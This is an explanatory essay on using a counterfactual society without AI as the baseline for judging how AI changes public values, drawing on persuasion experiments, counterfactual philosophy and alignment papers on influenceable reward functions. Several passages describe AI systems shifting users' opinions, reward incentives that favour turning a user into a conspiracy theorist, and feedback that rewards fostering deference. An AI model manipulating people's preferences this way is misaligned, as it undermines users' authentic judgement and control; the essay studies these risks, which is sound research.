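# A counterfactual society without AI as the reference point for judging value change

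## Why a world without AI has been proposed as a reference point

A no-AI baseline describes the values a society would have held without artificial intelligence (AI). It serves as a reference point for judging the values the society does hold. Public values here means the distribution of views among a society's members about what is good, right or important. A country can therefore have public values on a practice without agreeing about it, as when 60 percent of adults accept the practice and 40 percent reject it. The baseline is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if something had been different. Historians make such claims about wars and economists make them about taxes, but a no-AI baseline involves removing something much larger and asking how people's values would differ.

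Interest in such a baseline comes from AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human intentions or values. Alignment needs a set of intentions or values to aim for, but AI may change them.

### How the target can move

Suppose a company surveys what people want from an AI system, trains the system accordingly and releases it to millions of users. They ask it for advice, read its summaries and let it finish their sentences, and over some years their views drift toward those implicit in its answers. The company repeats the survey, finds that approval of the system has risen, and trains the next one on the new results. The survey can't show whether approval rose because the company improved the system or because users' views moved toward the system's, and in the worst case the system satisfies values that it helped to produce.

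In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses the term "performative target shift" to describe how an AI system's actions may influence the preferences and values by which people later evaluate it. His example is that wide contact with AI systems might gradually make people more willing to accept AI agency. Those people would then object less to systems that act on their own.

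Großmann wants targets fixed in advance, so that nobody can reconstruct them after seeing the results. One way to do this is to record the public's values before release and judge the system by them permanently. But Großmann also points out that norms change with culture, institutions and material conditions, and that widely held views on gender, sexuality or acceptable speech from some decades ago may be unacceptable today. A system still held to the values of 1960 would not reflect those of today's public. The no-AI baseline is an attempt to keep the benefit of fixing targets in advance while letting them change, but only as they would have changed without AI.

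Where people's values come from may matter even if they get what they value. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and counts deciding what one wants as part of it. On that definition, people who get everything they want from an AI system may still have lost some control if the system strongly influenced what they want.

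### What experiments show about AI and opinion

Exposure to AI is widespread. In February 2026, about half of US adults said they use AI chatbots, compared with a third in 2024 (Pew Research Center, 2026, *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots*). The two surveys worded the question differently, so the size of the rise is uncertain. In the 2026 survey, 13 percent said they get news from chatbots.

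Experiments can test whether exposure to AI changes what people think. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,912 people in proportion to the US population. Each read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to the founding of ethnic studies departments. Some participants read text from Wikipedia. Others read factually accurate summaries by OpenAI's model GPT-4o, in either a default version or one with a liberal or conservative slant. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

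Wikipedia readers averaged 3.47 and readers of the default AI summaries averaged 3.57, a small difference of 0.14 standard deviations. The deliberately liberal summaries moved opinion about twice as far, and the conservative ones moved it 0.11 points in the opposite direction. The default result bears most directly on the circle because nobody had asked the model for a slant. It is also the least certain, since the default summaries had no statistically significant effect in any group when Shu and colleagues looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately. They tested two events and one model, and measured opinions right after the reading.

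In *Science Advances*, Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues reported a larger shift. They built a writing application that suggests the next phrase as the user types, and set the suggestions to favour one side of an issue. Dolan (2026) describes their two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardized testing in schools. A control group wrote unaided, a second group wrote with the biased suggestions, and a third read the AI's arguments as a plain list before writing. On a five-point scale, the second group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group. The list had a weaker effect. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested words.

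In the other experiment, 1,097 people stated their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Those who received AI suggestions shifted toward the position in the suggestions, while the control group's opinions did not change. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference. Most of those who received AI help did not notice the bias, and about three-quarters called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

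The half-point shift is an estimate of what a biased assistant can do, since the researchers built the bias in. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, calls bias in such tools "a very plausible scenario" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. He may be right, but that is a forecast about companies and governments, which the experiments did not test. They also did not test whether the shift lasts for weeks or months, or builds up with repeated use.

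The main evidence on ordinary use outside the laboratory comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. An automated classifier rated each relevant conversation for "value judgment distortion potential", the degree to which the user handed moral judgement over to the AI. According to Anthropic's summary, about 1 in 2,100 conversations were severe cases, in which the user systematically outsources such judgement, and about 1 in 70 were mild.

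These are counts of occasions when influence could happen. Sharma and colleagues detected no case in the December sample in which a user's value judgements had actually been distorted, but they caution that their method catches such a case only if the user acknowledges the harm in the same conversation. The study also had no comparison group of people who did not use Claude, so it could not have detected even a large shift in values across users.

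Sharma and colleagues also present evidence about how users influence the system in return. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion (of beliefs, value judgements or actions) received more approval than the average conversation. They also tested a preference model, a program that scores answers during training as a stand-in for human judgement. It sometimes preferred the answer with more potential for distortion, although its developers had trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless. People who rate conversations may not be typical users, but human feedback is central to training these systems, and some of the feedback in this study favoured answers that encourage people to defer.

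These studies show that AI can shift people's opinions within a single sitting, slightly in conditions close to normal use and more when someone intends the shift. None of them shows that a whole country's public values have changed.

### Measuring a change and judging it

A baseline could serve two purposes, and treating them as one causes much confusion. An invented example, which later sections reuse, helps to separate them. Suppose that in 2022, 40 percent of adults in some country accept giving up privacy for convenience. In 2036, after years of heavy AI use, 60 percent do. How much of the rise did AI cause?

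Acceptance of the trade rose by 20 points between the two surveys, but opinion might have changed without AI. If *x* percent of people would have accepted the trade in 2036 had there been no AI, then AI contributed 60 − *x* points to the change, and other causes, such as younger generations replacing older ones, contributed *x* − 40.

| Acceptance in 2036 without AI (*x*) | Points due to AI | Points due to other causes |
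| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 30 | −10 |
| 40 | 20 | 0 |
| 52 | 8 | 12 |
| 60 | 0 | 20 |
| 70 | −10 | 30 |

Every row fits the same two surveys, so telling the rows apart requires measuring *x*. In the top row, the public would have moved toward privacy without AI, so AI accounts for more than the whole observed rise in acceptance. In the bottom row, acceptance would have risen further without AI.

Someone who knew *x* would still not know whether AI's effect was objectionable. In the middle row, assistants may have added the 8 points by explaining data protection law accurately, so that people who had worried needlessly stopped worrying, or by steering users toward surrendering data because the companies behind the assistants profited from it. If *x* is 60, AI had no net effect, but a dishonest advertising campaign may have produced all 20 points.

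Deciding whether a change was legitimate therefore also requires the premise that the values people would have held without AI have a better claim to authority than the values they hold. One argument for this premise is that a few companies supply the same AI systems to millions of people, whereas neighbours and newspapers don't shape opinion in this way. But that argument is about power, and measuring *x* cannot establish it.

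Sharma and colleagues make a similar distinction. They do not count a change in behaviour as disempowering in itself, and give the example of a person who gains satellite navigation and loses the ability to steer by the stars. They consider whether the person's beliefs are accurate, whether their value judgements are authentic, and whether their actions fit those values. This test of legitimacy compares people with their own values and does not use a society without AI as a reference point.

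### Two ways to read "what would have happened"

Both jobs require the sentence "without AI, *x* percent would have accepted the trade" to mean something. The supposition that there is no AI is called the antecedent. There are two standard accounts of such sentences.

The philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed one account of counterfactual sentences in the late 1960s and early 1970s. It uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. On this account, the sentence is true if *x* percent accept the trade in the worlds most like ours among those where the antecedent holds. A world that lacks both AI and the telephone is excluded because it differs from ours more than the supposition requires.

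The answer then depends on what makes one world more like ours than another, and on how to treat ties. Lewis allowed several worlds to be equally close and required the claim to hold in all of them. If acceptance is 45 percent in one of the closest worlds and 57 percent in another, then on his account there is no single figure that acceptance would have reached. Stalnaker's theory uses one closest world, though he accepted that which world that is may be unsettled. On either theory, the question about privacy might not be determinate, meaning that it might have no single definite answer, even one that nobody could find.

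The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the other account, which replaces worlds with a causal model: a list of variables, and an equation for each that gives its value in terms of its causes. To evaluate a counterfactual, one first uses the known facts to fill in the background conditions. Then one sets the variable in question to the supposed value, overriding whatever normally determines it. Last, one recalculates everything downstream. An invented model for the privacy case might be

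acceptance = 40 + 5*G* + 10*A* + 5*D*

where *G* is 1 if a new generation has come of age, *A* is 1 if AI is in wide use, and *D* is 1 if online services that demand personal data have spread. In 2036 all three are 1, and acceptance is 60. Now set *A* to 0. If the data-hungry services would have spread anyway, *D* stays at 1 and acceptance comes to 50. If they spread only because of AI, *D* falls to 0 as well and the answer is 45. The arithmetic is trivial, and the whole dispute is over which causes feed into which.

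Pearl's account fits the experiments well. Random assignment takes AI away from some participants during a task and leaves the rest of the world unchanged, so the control group shows directly what the others would, on average, have thought without it. Experimenters still have to choose what replaces the AI. Shu and colleagues chose Wikipedia, and a blank page might have given a different result. A whole society has no control group, since even people who never use a chatbot live among people who do. The comparison therefore has to come from a causal model, on the assumption that its other equations still hold once AI is removed.

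### Six views of the baseline

Some researchers define AI's influence as the departure from what would have happened without it, so they treat a world without AI as the natural baseline. Sceptics reply that there is no fact about what public values would have been in that world, so no research could find it. Others object that AI cannot be removed from a society it pervades without changing nearly everything that gave people's values their content. Some answer, on practical grounds, that courts and policymakers use estimated baselines all the time and that an approximate reconstruction is good enough. One can also accept that nobody can know the world without AI but hold that the idea of it can still guide judgement, as an ideal of perfect impartiality can guide a judge who never attains it. A final approach is to judge a change in values without any counterfactual, by looking at how the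 change came about and whether the people concerned can endorse it.

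## Which world without AI is meant

"No AI" can describe at least four different worlds. The privacy example treated them as one and used a single figure *x* for acceptance in 2036, but *x* may differ between them.

The society without AI could be one where companies never offered chatbots to the public. It could also be one where nobody developed machine learning, and so there are no recommender systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos and adverts each person sees. In a third version, which might be called silent AI, AI changes the economy and the sciences as it really did but never converses with ordinary people. In a fourth, the society could have had AI but chose to ban it.

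| World without AI | Divergence point | What people have instead | Acceptance in 2036 | Apparent effect of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No public chatbots | Late 2022 | Search engines, friends, professionals | 52% | 8 points |
| No machine learning | Decades before 2022 | Feeds in order of date, or chosen by editors | 45% | 15 points |
| Silent AI | Late 2022 | Human staff who pass on what AI works out | 57% | 3 points |
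| A ban on AI | When opinion turned against AI | Whatever the law still allows | 35% | 25 points |

The figures are invented. The last column subtracts each from the 60 percent who accept the trade in the real 2036.

The world without public chatbots requires the smallest change. Its history diverges from the real one in late 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Everything before then, including the 2022 survey, stays the same, and recommender systems remain in use afterwards.

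A world without machine learning would have diverged from ours decades ago, because companies used machine learning to filter spam and rank search results long before the public chatted with it. The 2022 survey therefore falls after the divergence. Without machine learning, acceptance that year might have been 34 percent instead of 40, so the 15 points include any effect machine learning had on opinion before the first survey.

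Silent AI and the world without chatbots both lack the conversations, but silent AI keeps the new medicines, cheap services and lost jobs of 2036. The 5-point difference between them, from 57 to 52 percent, is therefore the chatbots' influence through the economy and the sciences. The 3 points between 60 and 57 percent came from the conversations themselves. Recommender systems and other machine learning account for the remaining 7 of the 15 points.

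The effect attributed to each cause depends on which is removed first. Suppose removing the economic effects but leaving the talk in place lowers acceptance from 60 to 56. Removing the talk as well then lowers it by 4 points, to 52, whereas removing the talk first lowered it by only 3. This happens when causes overlap. For example, a chatbot cannot win over someone already won over by the convenience of AI services.

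### Which facts can stay fixed

Some combinations of changed and unchanged facts make no sense. The philosopher Nelson Goodman called the requirement that the facts fit together "cotenability". Fearon (1991), in *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, explains it as one of two conditions on a sound counterfactual. The first is that the antecedent, combined with suitable theories and facts, must imply the outcome. The second is that those facts must be cotenable with the antecedent, meaning they could still have held if the antecedent had been true.

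Fearon's example is the theory that a "cult of the offensive", a widespread belief that attackers had the advantage, helped cause the First World War. One critic replied that leaders who believed defenders had the advantage would have faced a different strategic problem, which could also have led to war. If he is right, a counterfactual 1914 without the belief would also have to differ in other ways.

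The online services in the privacy example, which collect large amounts of data, raise the same problem. If companies collect that much data mainly because machine learning makes it profitable, a world without machine learning would have those services only if there were some other reason for them.

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin included cotenability among six criteria for historical counterfactuals in 1996. *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (Virmajoki, 2020) discusses all six. Clarity means specifying the cause and the outcome and, ideally, changing one cause at a time. Under the minimal-rewrite rule, the antecedent should alter as few well-established facts as possible, which excludes, for example, a Napoleon with missiles. Under the other three criteria, the principles linking antecedent and outcome should agree with established theory and with statistical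 findings, and should have implications that researchers can test on real events.

Under the minimal-rewrite rule, the world without public chatbots is a better choice than the world without machine learning. *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (Lebow, 2000) makes a similar distinction between "plausible" and "miracle" counterfactuals. Archduke Franz Ferdinand could plausibly have survived his visit to Sarajevo in 1914, since his car stopped in front of the assassin only because the procession had taken a wrong turn. A world without nuclear weapons is a miracle counterfactual because it would require rewriting a century of science and politics, although a plausible change might have altered when the weapons arrived. By this standard, a three-year delay in the arrival of chatbots is plausible, while a 2036 without machine learning is a miracle.

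Lebow considers miracle counterfactuals useful for testing theories and assessing outcomes. Virmajoki also denies that the minimal-rewrite rule is universal, since even a far-fetched change can reveal what caused what. He says the practical drawback is that there may be no real cases to compare with the imagined one. This is a serious problem when imagining a society without machine learning, because no rich country went without it in the 2020s.

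Silent AI is also hard to keep consistent because much of AI's economic effect may come from systems that explain, advise and negotiate, and removing the talk would remove some of that effect. By contrast, a program that predicts protein shapes can speed up medicine even if patients never talk to it.

One contributor to an online forum on AI safety considers the extreme case of a superintelligence that pursues whatever people want. Its influence would change people's values, and it would then pursue the changed values. The contributor compares this to a self-driving car that steers wherever the weather-vane on its front points. To avoid this, the system could try to work out how values would have developed in a society that had everything superintelligence makes possible, but not the superintelligence itself. The contributor finds this counterfactual far-fetched, and suspects that even a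 superintelligence could not work it out and that people would not want it to.

That is an intuition about a limiting case, and it has less force against narrower systems. But it suggests that the idea of silent AI becomes less coherent as AI becomes more capable, because more of what a society has comes from systems that also influence what people want.

### Elster's dilemma

The political scientist Jon Elster raised a more general difficulty in a dispute over American railroads. The economic historian Robert Fogel had argued that the US economy would have grown only slightly more slowly in the nineteenth century without railroads, partly because Americans would have invented the internal combustion engine sooner. Elster objected that this claim requires a theory of how inventions come about. A theory strong enough to predict earlier cars would presumably also predict the railroads, which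 would rule out the imagined America without them. A weaker theory would leave that America possible, but then nobody could tell what would have replaced the railroads.

The same dilemma affects any claim about what people would have had instead of AI. Without chatbots, they might have taken advice from much better search engines, or from cheap call centres staffed by human experts. To say which, we need a theory of how companies respond to fast chips, plentiful data and demand for quick answers. But a theory that can predict the substitute from those conditions may well predict chatbots too, which would contradict the assumption that they don't exist.

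Fearon replies that whether an event had to happen has no direct bearing on what it caused. A critic has to show that the counterfactual fails on cotenability, meaning that removing the event would also have changed something else that affected the outcome. Virmajoki makes a similar point with bacteria that double every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. If there had been 8,000 at the last count, there would have been 16,000 an hour later. That statement is clear even though the growth rate makes 8,000 impossible at that count. One changes a single value and applies the theory from there, as in Pearl's method.

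This reply answers the logical objection, but one change may not keep AI away for 14 years. If no company releases a chatbot in 2022, the chips, data and demand are still there in 2023 and every later year, so something has to keep stopping chatbots until 2036. Elster wanted historians to find a branching point from which history could have led to the counterfactual situation. For a United States without railroads, this meant starting around 1830, when railroads arrived there, and working forward to 1890. Anyone who does the same for AI has to say what kept stopping it, and a law is the obvious candidate.

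### A society that bans AI

A ban explains why a society has no AI, but a public that banned AI, and kept the ban while other countries profited from the technology, probably cared more about privacy or trusted companies less to begin with. In the table, acceptance in this society is 35 percent, 10 points lower than in the world without machine learning, even though a ban removes no more technology. Those 10 points reflect what sort of society would choose a ban. Counting them as an effect of AI would be a mistake, because assuming a ban also means assuming some of the values that the baseline was supposed to estimate.

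Scholars disagree about whether to reason back from a ban to its causes. *Counterfactuals, Thought Experiments and Singular Causal Analysis in History* contrasts David Lewis's method with the practice of historians. Lewis borrowed an example about two friends, Jim and Jack, who quarrelled yesterday. One answer is that if Jim asked for help today, Jack would refuse because he is still angry. The other is that Jim is too proud to ask after a quarrel, so if he asked, there must have been no quarrel, and Jack would help. Lewis took the first answer as standard. On his method, one supposes that a small miracle brings about the antecedent, in this case Jim's request, without reasoning back to what would have led to it.

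Historians often construct a counterfactual by going back to an earlier change that could have led to it. When the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong asked whether a firmer Britain could have stopped Hitler in 1938, he considered whether Anthony Eden, Duff Cooper or Winston Churchill might have been prime minister, because Neville Chamberlain was too confident in appeasement to take a firmer line.

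For AI, the historians' method gives the 35 percent figure. Lewis's method would impose the ban but keep the public's earlier values as they were in reality, which might give a figure near 45 percent. The second answer is closer to what a no-AI baseline needs, although it describes a strange society that obeys a law it had no motive to pass. An outside cause, such as a foreign embargo on advanced chips, could avoid this strangeness. But an embargo would also make the country poorer and perhaps more suspicious of foreigners, which could affect its values too.

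Virmajoki gives a more everyday example, asking whether he would have eaten bread if there had been no oatmeal in his kitchen. The answer depends on why the oatmeal was missing. If he had skipped the shopping, there would have been no bread either, but if his children had eaten the oatmeal, the bread would still be there. He recommends removing only the oatmeal and leaving the rest of the kitchen unchanged, though it is harder to remove only AI from a country.

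### One person without AI and a society without it

In the first three worlds nobody talks with AI, and under a ban only people who break the law do. By contrast, a study that compares AI users with people who abstain estimates what happens when one person stays away from AI while everyone else keeps using it.

Suppose three-quarters of adults in the privacy example use chatbots in 2036. Among them, 61 percent accept the trade, compared with 57 percent of abstainers, which gives the overall 60 percent. A researcher who treats the abstainers as the no-AI group will conclude that chatbots added 4 points. But the abstainers read articles that chatbots helped to write, work for managers who consult chatbots, and talk to friends who have picked up views from chatbots. If 52 percent of each group would have accepted the trade in a world without public chatbots, then chatbots added 9 points among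 users and 5 among abstainers. The average effect across all adults is then 8 points, twice the researcher's estimate.

Researchers call this a contaminated control group, because the people who were supposed to go without the treatment have received some of it. The error can also go the other way, if abstainers react against their neighbours' habits and become more protective of their privacy. People who abstain may also have distrusted technology companies already, so some of the gap could predate the chatbots. This is the only one of the three problems that random assignment would deal with.

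A social media experiment shows how much the two kinds of absence can differ. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked US college students for the lowest payment they would accept to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. They told the students that a computer would generate a payment. A student whose price was below that payment could receive it for deactivating, so students gained nothing by exaggerating.

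When everyone else stayed on the platform, users wanted an average of $55 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram. The researchers then described a larger study, which would go ahead if they recruited two-thirds of the university's students. If the other participants had also been asked to leave for payment, users wanted only $39 and $37. Finally, the students priced an option in which all participants, themselves included, would deactivate. On average, users would pay $24 to have everyone off TikTok and $6 to have everyone off Instagram. By this measure, 60 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed.

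The most common reason users gave for staying was fear of missing out. Bursztyn and colleagues argue that the usual way of valuing a platform uses the wrong alternative, which is abstaining while others use it. The average TikTok user demanded $55 to leave while others stayed and offered $24 to have TikTok shut down on campus. These amounts add up to $79, which by the researchers' definitions is roughly what it costs that user to be off the platform while others are on it. *Product market traps in social media*, a later summary by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), reports that the average offer to shut down TikTok on campus rises to $43 when non-users are included.

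The sample was selective, since only 57 percent of TikTok users and 46 percent of Instagram users agreed to take part. The pattern also depends on the product, because students still placed a positive value on navigation apps when the alternative was for everyone to lose them. AI may resemble TikTok in some uses and maps in others. The students were also pricing a platform, not reporting moral or political opinions. But the experiment shows that a comparison with abstainers can get even the direction of a product's effect wrong, so such a comparison is weak evidence about a society without AI.

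### Whether the purpose can select a world

Lebow argues that the method should suit the counterfactual's purpose, and purpose does rule out some worlds. A regulator who wants to know what the release of chatbots did should compare the real 2036 with a world without public chatbots. Someone worried that a system's answers shape the opinions by which people later judge it has more use for the world with silent AI, which isolates the effect of AI talking to people. A legislature considering a ban in 2036 needs a forecast, rather than any of the four worlds, of how its own public, 60 percent of whom accept the trade, would change after a ban.

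Knowing the purpose still leaves many details of the imagined world undecided. The regulator has to decide whether companies in that world use language models internally, and whether citizens can reach foreign chatbots. Whether the world would have a definite outcome even after all these decisions is a separate dispute. People may also disagree about the purpose, or choose a world because they like the result it gives. An AI company would benefit from choosing silent AI, which makes the effect 3 points, while a campaigner against the company would benefit from choosing the ban, which makes it 25.

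Lebow describes the same problem in judgements of the First World War. The conventional view is that the Allied victory was good because it stopped Germany from dominating Europe. Lebow argues that it was a disaster for Polish Jews, since a German victory would almost certainly have meant no Hitler and no Holocaust. He thinks it worth investigating how often people use counterfactuals to reach their evaluations and how often they choose them to justify positions they already hold.

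Choosing a baseline requires a moral judgment, even from someone with no stake in the answer. Suppose many people accept the loss of privacy because AI has led every bank and clinic to require their data. In the silent AI world, those requirements remain, so the resulting change in values is part of the background. In the world without chatbots, the requirements disappear to the extent that chatbots caused them, and to that extent the change counts as an effect of AI. Choosing between the two means deciding whether a baseline should remove economic pressure. People who agree on an answer can still guard against picking a convenient world by naming it before anyone estimates how much values have changed relative to it.

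## The view that AI influence is the departure from what would have happened without it

When we say that an AI system influenced someone, we compare how that person turned out with how they might otherwise have turned out. The claim is incomplete until we specify that alternative. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask "relative to what?" and answer that influence is relative to how the person would have developed without the system.

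The best argument for this choice is that, under other reference points, a system that does nothing can count as having influence. If we measured influence against the values people would hold when fully informed, a system that sat unused on a server would count as having influenced everyone, because nobody is fully informed. Measuring against the values people held five years ago has a similar result, because a teenager's values change in five years with or without the system. If the reference point is the system's absence, an unused system has no influence, and changes that would have happened anyway don't count. This comparison also doesn't require deciding which values are good.

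### Influence in a model of changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues start from the Markov decision process, the standard model of an AI system that acts in steps. At each step the system observes the current state, takes an action and receives a reward, and the state changes. A fixed reward function determines the reward, and in alignment research this function usually represents what a person wants.

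In a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), the person can change too. Besides states and actions, the model has a set of "cognitive states" that the person could be in, each written θ. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same action can score well when the person is in one cognitive state and badly when they are in another. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state and next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action. A cognitive state includes anything that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions, so even getting tired may change someone's reward function.

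A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The model assumes that there is an inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. This policy gives a probability to every path that the person's cognitive state could take over time, and Carroll and colleagues call the resulting distribution the natural reward evolution. A policy π influences the person if it leads to a different distribution:

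*P*(path | π) ≠ *P*(path | inaction)

The definition compares probabilities, so it does not assume that only one outcome was possible without AI. In the privacy example, acceptance without AI might have been equally likely to end at 45 or 57 percent, and the baseline would then be both outcomes at equal odds. The definition also compares whole paths rather than end points. If AI raised acceptance to 70 percent in 2030 and it fell back to 60 by 2036, AI influenced the public even if acceptance would have been 60 percent in 2036 anyway.

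Under this definition, an AI system can have influence without intending to, since a system that acts at random can still change the odds of an outcome. Any change in the odds counts as influence, whatever its size, so a separate measure is needed for how much influence the system had.

### Bob and the conspiracy content

One of the paper's examples shows why the reference point matters for training. At each step, a system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy content or do nothing. The content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. Bob scores a step of conspiracy content at −100 in his natural state and +100 as a conspiracy theorist. Suppose, for simplicity, that doing nothing always scores 0.

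One way to train the system is to score each step by the preferences Bob has at that moment. If the system shows him conspiracy content at every step, the first step scores −100 and each later step scores +100. Another way is to score every step by the preferences he would have had under the inaction policy. Bob stays in his natural state under that policy, so each step of conspiracy content scores −100.

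| Steps of conspiracy content | Total by Bob's current preferences | Total by Bob's natural preferences | Total for doing nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −100 | −100 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | −200 | 0 |
| 3 | 100 | −300 | 0 |
| 10 | 800 | −1,000 | 0 |

Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist breaks even at the second step and produces a net gain from the third when judged by his current preferences, but it never produces a net gain when judged by his natural preferences, the ones he would have had without the AI's influence.

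Carroll and colleagues argue that the recommender systems some companies train by trial and error to maximise clicks already score roughly by current preferences, because each click records what the user wants at that moment. They also prove a more general result for models in which the system can cause one irreversible change in the person. If the person's average score after the change is higher than any average the system could reach without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Planning over a shorter period does not reliably prevent influence, because some influence raises the score immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets the next click even though it later makes users trust the site less.

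A simpler remedy would be to record Bob's preferences at the start and use them throughout. If he starts in his natural state, this gives the same result as the natural baseline. But if he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the recorded preferences reward conspiracy content at every step, and the system keeps him as he is, even though he would have changed his mind after one step if the system had left him alone. The natural baseline accounts for that change. It scores the content at +100 for the first step and −100 from then on, so the system has an incentive to stop showing it. A no-AI baseline is supposed to have this advantage over a target fixed at the start.

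### Three ways to put the baseline to work

Defining influence leaves open what a system should do about it. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives for a system, three of which depend on the inaction policy. In the formulas below, *R*(θ, *t*) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to step *t*, and θₜ is the person's cognitive state at that step.

The "natural shifts" objective generalises the scoring that protected Bob. The system maximises the expected value of

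Σ *P*(θₜ = θ | inaction) × *R*(θ, *t*)

summed over every step and every cognitive state. Each possible version of the person has a say in proportion to how likely that version would have been without the system.

This goes wrong for Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy, but he does nothing about it. If the system motivates him, he becomes a poet, hates it, and scores each further step at −10. He would have stayed ambitious if the system had left him alone, so the natural-shifts objective scores every step by ambitious Derek's preferences. The best policy under that objective is to push him into poetry and keep him there. Evaluating a system by people's natural preferences can thus lead it to change those preferences.

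The natural-shifts objective also prevents the system from improving on natural development. In another example, Diana has an AI personal trainer. When tired, she does not want it to nudge her, but once energised she would. The numbers and transitions are identical to those in Bob's example, so no rule based only on the numbers can treat the two differently. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and might want it to nudge Diana, but under this objective it leaves both alone.

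The two cases may differ in how the change comes about. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "preference-change preferences" for what people want from the process that forms their preferences. A DR-MDP can represent such wishes only indirectly, through the scores people give to the system's actions.

The "constrained" objective forbids influence altogether. The system maximises the expected value of Σ *R*(θₜ, *t*), the total score by the person's current preferences, subject to

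*P*(path | π) = *P*(path | inaction)

This rule protects Derek as well as Bob, but it allows the system to do very little. A cognitive state includes beliefs, so a tutor would break the rule by teaching a pupil something the pupil would not otherwise have learned.

The third objective, ParetoUD, permits influence that no version of the person would regret. UD stands for "unambiguous desirability". Let *EU*(θ, π) be the total score that a person in cognitive state θ expects from policy π. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

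*EU*(θ, π) ≥ *EU*(θ, inaction)

for every cognitive state the person could reach. The system picks a policy that passes this test and that no other passing policy beats for one version of the person without being worse for another.

Taylor, for instance, can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor the cook and Taylor the teacher would disagree about which career is better, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. In most of the other examples, some version of the person objects, so the system must do nothing.

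One exception is Charlie, who drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The system can make him more anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. ParetoUD permits this, even though he now worries more and still misses his target.

| What the system maximises | Bob | Derek | Diana | Charlie |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
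| Score by current preferences | Shows conspiracy content | Does nothing | Nudges her | Does nothing |
| Natural shifts | Does nothing | Pushes him into poetry | Does nothing | Makes him anxious |
| Constrained | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| ParetoUD | Does nothing | Does nothing | Does nothing | Makes him anxious |

Carroll and colleagues do not fully endorse any of the eight objectives, because they conclude that each one either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. So although they define influence by comparison with what would have happened without the system, they do not claim that natural development is always best, or that a departure from it is always wrong.

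### Estimating natural development

The examples assume that someone knows how Bob or Derek would have developed if left alone. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, describes an attempt to estimate this from data. The researchers train a model on records of what a recommender showed its users and what they chose. The model learns to infer the users' preferences and predict how those preferences will change. The researchers can then simulate how the same users' preferences would develop under a different recommender, including one that nobody has released.

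Their ideal baseline was people who could access and process all content. No such people exist, so they instead used a recommender that shows items at random. Neither baseline is quite the same as having no recommender. The ideal one assumes users with extraordinary abilities, and people without a recommender get their reading from editors and friends, who do not choose at random.

The study used simulated users, so the researchers could look up their true preferences. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 by the preferences users had at the time of each recommendation. The same recommendations scored −1.09 by users' natural preferences, the ones they would have had with the random recommender. The researchers then trained a version that also had to score well by users' initial and natural preferences. It scored 4.57 by natural preferences and 5.28 by current ones, which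 is about 30 percent less engagement than the first recommender achieved.

These figures come from runs in which the researchers knew exactly how the simulated users changed. When they used their learned model instead, the estimates were less accurate but still ranked the penalised recommender above the unpenalised one. They had also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. The study is therefore good evidence that a company could use such a baseline in training, but weak evidence about how much real recommenders change people.

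In practice, it is often unclear what counts as inaction, because a feed has to show something. In the 2024 paper's clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction because a feed ranked by upvotes would probably show it, but they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. They cite the 2022 study and 2021 work by Huszár and colleagues as earlier attempts to approximate inaction.

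### Removing the motive to influence

Another approach leaves some influence in place but removes the system's reason to seek it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. Political beliefs are one of their examples. They train a system to maximise only the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part. When the system evaluates a plan, it assumes the delicate part will develop as it would under some default action.

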